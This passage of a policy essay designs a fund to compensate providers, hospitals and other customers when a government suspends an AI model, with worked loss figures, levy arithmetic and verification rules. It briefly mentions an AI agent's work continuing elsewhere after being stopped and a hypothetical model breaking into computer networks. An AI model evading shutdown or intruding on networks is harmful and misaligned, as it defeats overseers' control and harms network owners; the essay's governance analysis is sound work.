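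The scheme could set separate tests for customers and providers. Customers could claim for any safety halt that lasted more than a few days, including one the provider chose itself. Providers could claim only if a government had halted their model as a precaution and investigators later cleared it. The scheme would have to exclude the ordinary retirement of old models, or providers would use the fund to pay for their own business decisions.

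### Who may claim, and from what date?

Losses from a suspension spread from one business to the next, so the scheme needs a limit on who can claim. It could pay only the provider and its direct customers, but clinics often buy their note-taking software from a small company that buys access to the model, so they would be left out. The scheme could let the software company claim on the clinics' behalf and require it to pass the money on. The Kill Switch bill would require a provider under an order to notify its users, as far as practicable, and tell them how the order might affect them. The fund could use those notices to identify possible claimants.

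The fishing buybacks showed why payments should depend on a date already past, but AI companies grow so fast that the date is hard to choose. Anthropic had roughly twelve times as many customers worth at least $100,000 in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A fund that covered only last year's level of use would therefore leave most current use uncovered.

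A rolling date would work better. A contract could qualify once the customer had used the service for six months, unless the customer signed after an official warning about that model. Providers could still build up dependence, but they would have to serve each customer for six months first.

### Which losses, and what share of them?

Officials can check emergency costs, such as temporary staff, against invoices. Lost profits are much easier to exaggerate. A scheme that covered only emergency costs would be cheap to run, but it would pay nothing to the translation agency, which lost $45,000 of business but hired nobody.

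A provider may also lose some customers for good. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. But officials would struggle to tell which customers left because of the suspension and which preferred a rival's newer model. For example, Anthropic's growth slowed last summer, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of this to stronger competition. So it seems best to stop paying providers on the day the service returns.

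Covering every loss in full would remove the reason to keep a backup. A scheme could pay providers half of their loss and public services 80%, because a hospital has fewer ways to absorb the rest. It might pay the full amount if a court found that the order had no basis. Under the Kill Switch bill, a provider could ask a federal appeals court to review an order within 60 days. It is safer for the court to decide whether the order had a basis, because the agency would have to admit an expensive mistake.

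### A thirty-day claim

Suppose a provider called Cedar has $100 million a day in sales. The government halts its newest model for 30 days as a precaution, and customers move $60 million a day of that business to Cedar's older models. Cedar loses $40 million a day in sales but avoids $10 million a day in costs. Its net loss is $30 million a day, or $900 million in total.

A scheme that covers half of this amount pays Cedar $450 million. A 1% levy on Cedar's annual revenue of $36.5 billion raises $365 million a year, so collecting the money takes about 15 months.

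Cedar's size is realistic. Anthropic took in $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to thezvi. The $10 million is also roughly in line with Anthropic's costs. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate, the serving costs on $40 million of lost sales would be about $6 million a day, and commission to cloud partners would add roughly $3 million.

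But Cedar may have to keep paying for some of those chips. Fixed commitments made up about 80% of Anthropic's planned compute spending, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If Cedar could avoid only a fifth of its serving costs, it would save around $4 million a day, and its net loss would rise to $36 million.

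The result changes much more if Cedar's older models have to stop too. Cedar then loses all $100 million of its daily sales. Its avoided costs might stay at $10 million a day or grow in line with its lost sales, to $25 million.

| | Only the newest model stops | All models stop, $10 million a day avoided | All models stop, $25 million a day avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net loss per day | $30 million | $90 million | $75 million |
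| Net loss over 30 days | $900 million | $2.7 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Half of the loss | $450 million | $1.35 billion | $1.125 billion |
| Time to raise it with a 1% levy | 15 months | 44 months | 37 months |

A hospital that uses Cedar's newest model has its own claim for emergency replacement costs. Temporary staff cost $20,000 a day, but the hospital saves $2,000 a day in fees. If it can move to an older model after three days, it loses $54,000 on staff, net of the saved fees, and $60,000 on connecting and testing the replacement, for a total of $114,000. If no model is available, it needs the staff for all 30 days and loses $540,000.

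At 80%, the fund would owe the hospital $91,200 in the first case and $432,000 in the second. A thousand such hospitals would be owed $432 million if every model stopped, almost as much as Cedar would have received when only its newest model stopped. The hospitals couldn't wait 14 months for the levy to raise that much, so the fund would need cash in hand or permission to borrow. It should also pay hospitals before providers.

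### Measured losses or a fixed daily sum?

The scheme could pay Cedar half of its measured loss or a fixed $15 million a day. Both come to $450 million in the example, but the fixed sum gives Cedar twice as much reason to help its customers move work to its older models. If Cedar persuades them to move another $10 million of work a day, it keeps the whole $10 million under the fixed sum. If it is paid half of its loss, the payment falls by $5 million a day because the measured loss is smaller, so Cedar is only $5 million better off.

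Measuring losses also means agreeing on what would have happened without the halt. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% from one quarter to the next last summer, or about 13% a month. If Cedar's sales would have grown by 13%, to $113 million a day, its net loss would be $43 million a day instead of $30 million. Officials would underpay a growing company if they relied on past sales, but accepting the company's own forecast would encourage it to exaggerate.

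Savings are just as hard to measure. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between customers and research, according to Tom's Hardware, and a suspended provider could put idle chips to valuable use. Some savings may disappear years later. Mint's *Explained* notes that Anthropic must make up any shortfall in its promised spending with Amazon, under a contract that runs to April 2036. A provider that uses less computing during a halt might owe the difference when the contract ends or make it up by using more later, and an official settling the claim in 2027 couldn't know which.

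A fixed sum could overpay a firm. If nearly all of Cedar's customers switched to older models and its loss fell to $10 million a day, the $15 million payment would make the halt profitable. The fund could pay a modest fixed sum during the halt and settle the rest from audited accounts, up to a cap, as Germany will do with LEAG. Small customers could receive a fixed sum based on their past monthly bills.

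### Cash, credits, other models or computing time

Cash suits a hospital that has to pay temporary staff this week. Credits for future use, like Boeing's discounts, suit customers who can wait.

Access to another model is often the best form of payment because it prevents much of the loss. In the example, moving to an older model cuts the hospital's loss from $540,000 to $114,000. The bill before the U.S. Congress lists moving work that depends on the suspended system to a backup or an earlier version among the measures that officials should consider. An older model doesn't help if it has the same flaw, so a backup from another provider is safer.

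A suspended provider may also have a lot of idle computing time. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $100 million a day, once all the promised computing capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. During a halt, a government could buy some of a provider's idle time for hospitals running permitted models or for researchers investigating the danger. The provider would recover some of its costs, and taxpayers would get useful computing time for their money. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody ran the suspended model on the same chips.

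### Whose money?

In the worked example, Cedar both pays the levy and receives the payment, so the fund mostly lends Cedar its own money. If five providers of Cedar's size each pay 1%, the fund collects $1.825 billion a year and can raise Cedar's $450 million in three months. But if all five have to stop their newest models, their claims total $2.25 billion, which again takes 15 months to raise.

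Providers would probably pass the levy on to customers. The translation agency would pay an extra $100 on its $10,000 monthly bill. That could be a fair insurance premium if the agency can claim from the fund, but it would be a bad deal if only providers can.

The Kill Switch bill would generally cover providers that earn at least $500 million a year from a system. The levy could use the same threshold, so that any firm the government can order to stop also contributes. The levy could also vary with risk. *Acting with AI* suggests lower insurance premiums for systems with good safeguards and surcharges for systems without them.

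Politicians have already proposed charging AI companies for other purposes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an AI Horizon Fund, through which technology firms would help pay for support for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Another proposal would use a one-time stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Either fund could set money aside for suspensions, but AI shares would make a poor reserve because their price would probably fall just when the fund needed to sell them.

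Public budgets can raise money faster, but Tran warns that state-backed funds for AI harm could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. The case for public money is stronger for a precautionary halt, because the government causes the loss to protect the public. Taxpayers could reasonably pay the hospitals even if they gave Cedar nothing.

States could also contribute to an international fund. The Paris Convention's three layers total at least €1.5 billion, enough for perhaps three or four claims like Cedar's, or only one if Cedar had to suspend all its models. Tran notes that high fixed minimums could exclude poorer countries, so contributions based on national income, as in the Montreal Protocol's fund, would suit AI better.

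### Proof that the system is off

Under the bill, a provider would first confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this through audits, data from the provider's systems, on-site inspections or other technical reviews. The fund could release each payment after such a check.

The inspectors may have to check many places. Perez warns that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its work running elsewhere. If Cedar sells its model through three cloud companies, it would need to show that all three had switched the model off. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests starting with cheaper monitoring and sending inspectors or examining logs only when that raises an alarm. It leaves open which of these methods would be realistic.

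Payment could also make providers more willing to comply. Halting its newest model would cost Cedar $30 million a day, but the bill's highest fine is $20 million a day, so Cedar would save at least $10 million a day by ignoring the order. With half of its loss covered, complying would cost Cedar $15 million a day, less than the highest fine. Open defiance seems unlikely because the government could also go to court, but the same arithmetic applies to a provider that delays complying. If Cedar had to halt every model and its avoided costs stayed at $10 million a day, it would still lose $45 million a day after half payment, and the fine would again be cheaper.

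A fund that supports a halt agreed between states also needs a rule for ending payments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause AI development and examines whether one should restart after catching the other cheating. In its baseline example, which uses illustrative numbers, restarting recovers strategic value of 1.2 but brings 0.8 in development spending and added danger, for a net gain of 0.4. If a fund paid the honest country more than 0.4 to stay paused, that country would no longer want to restart, and its rival could cheat without fearing a response. Payments that depend on staying paused should therefore end for both countries once inspectors confirm a breach.

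### Agreeing before the halt or afterwards

A government could sign contracts with providers and essential users before any suspension, setting the daily rate, the proof required and the maximum payment. Hospitals could then plan their staffing, and providers could give up their right to sue in return. Agreeing on a rule should also be easier before anyone knows whose model will fail. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, some companies already ask their AI vendors for ways to shut systems down. They could negotiate payment terms at the same time.

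With an early contract, both sides have to guess the losses from a suspension. Cedar could lose $30 million or $90 million a day, and a rate agreed two years earlier might reflect a much smaller company. People who hadn't signed would get nothing.

Officials who set compensation after a suspension can use the actual losses and include victims nobody had foreseen. But they may take years, and the victims who lobby best may get the most. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that compensation followed only 65 of the incidents of AI harm it examined, about 6%. AI companies paid in 53 of these cases. Company discretion or legal negotiation usually decided the outcome, and the people affected had little say. Some of the other incidents may have caused no loss that warranted compensation, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on being compensated without a prior agreement.

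Hospitals and other essential users need the contract most, because they have to spend money immediately. Providers can wait for a settlement if the rules for calculating it are already in place.

### Is the bill simply too large?

Suppose all five providers have to stop every model for 30 days, and their avoided costs don't rise. Paying half of their net losses would cost $6.75 billion, equal to 3.7 years of the whole industry's levy, before any payment to the hospitals. A scheme funded by a 1% levy can't credibly promise this much.

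The best response is to pay fewer claimants. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. A loss of $900 million would be less than 1% of that, so the main reason to pay such a company is to buy its consent. A smaller provider in danger of failing could get a loan.

If the scheme paid providers nothing, one year's levy from the five firms would cover 80% of the emergency costs of about 4,200 hospitals like the one in the example. This would be useful, but it would still exclude the translation agency and most other businesses. Including them would require a higher levy or public money.

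### Paying providers to become indispensable

A cut-off date limits a provider's incentive to make customers dependent, but charging the provider for the risk reduces that incentive more directly. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a month-long halt of Cedar's models. A hospital with no backup adds 10% × $432,000 = $43,200 a year to the fund's expected costs. If Cedar has to pay that amount for each such hospital, it gains nothing from keeping them dependent. If a backup from another provider costs less than $43,200 a year per hospital, Cedar would do better to help arrange one.

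Somebody has to estimate the 10%, and there is little evidence to base the estimate on. But even a rough charge would be better than offering the same protection for free.

### The developer at fault

If Alder's model breaks into computer networks and the fund pays Alder for the resulting halt, the scheme rewards the company that caused the danger. A rule excluding Alder would be easy to write, but investigators may need months to find out whether its model was at fault. The fund could pay providers' customers immediately and hold back payments to all providers until the investigation ends. If Alder turned out to be responsible, the fund would recover from Alder what it had paid Alder's customers.

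This resembles the nuclear rule that sends claims to the operator. Tran reports that Germany and Austria objected to that rule, partly because one operator might be unable to carry the whole risk. The same objection would apply to a startup that had built a product on someone else's model. If the flaw was in the underlying model, it would make more sense to recover the money from that model's maker, and large providers could be required to hold insurance to cover such claims.

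Alder would then have a reason to hide early signs of trouble. The Kill Switch bill would make officials consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure when they set fines. The fund could similarly recover less from a provider that reported the problem promptly. The discount should be large enough to encourage prompt reporting while still leaving Alder with some of the cost.

### When the fund runs dry

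A fund that collects $1 million a day from its levy and pays Cedar $15 million a day spends fifteen days of income on each day of suspension. If Cedar had paid in for two years before the halt, the $730 million collected would last 48 days. A year-long halt would cost $5.475 billion, or fifteen years of levy income.

Borrowing has a limit too. If the fund borrowed $5.475 billion at 6.97%, the rate charged on the West Coast fishing loan, it would owe about $382 million in interest in the first year, more than the entire levy. The debt would keep growing unless Cedar's sales or the levy rate rose.

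The fund could raise outside money by selling catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but let the issuer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. Tran describes these bonds as a way for insurers to pass risk to capital markets. In this case, the fund could keep the money if a suspension lasted longer than 60 days. Investors would probably demand a high return, because there is almost no history to show how likely such a suspension is.

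Limiting how long payments last would protect the fund more reliably. The fund could pay providers for at most 30 days and hospitals for at most 90, after which the legislature would have to vote for more money. But the legislature might not act, leaving hospitals without payments just as their own reserves are running out. The law could reduce that risk by requiring the vote by day 60, when hospitals would still have a month of payments left.
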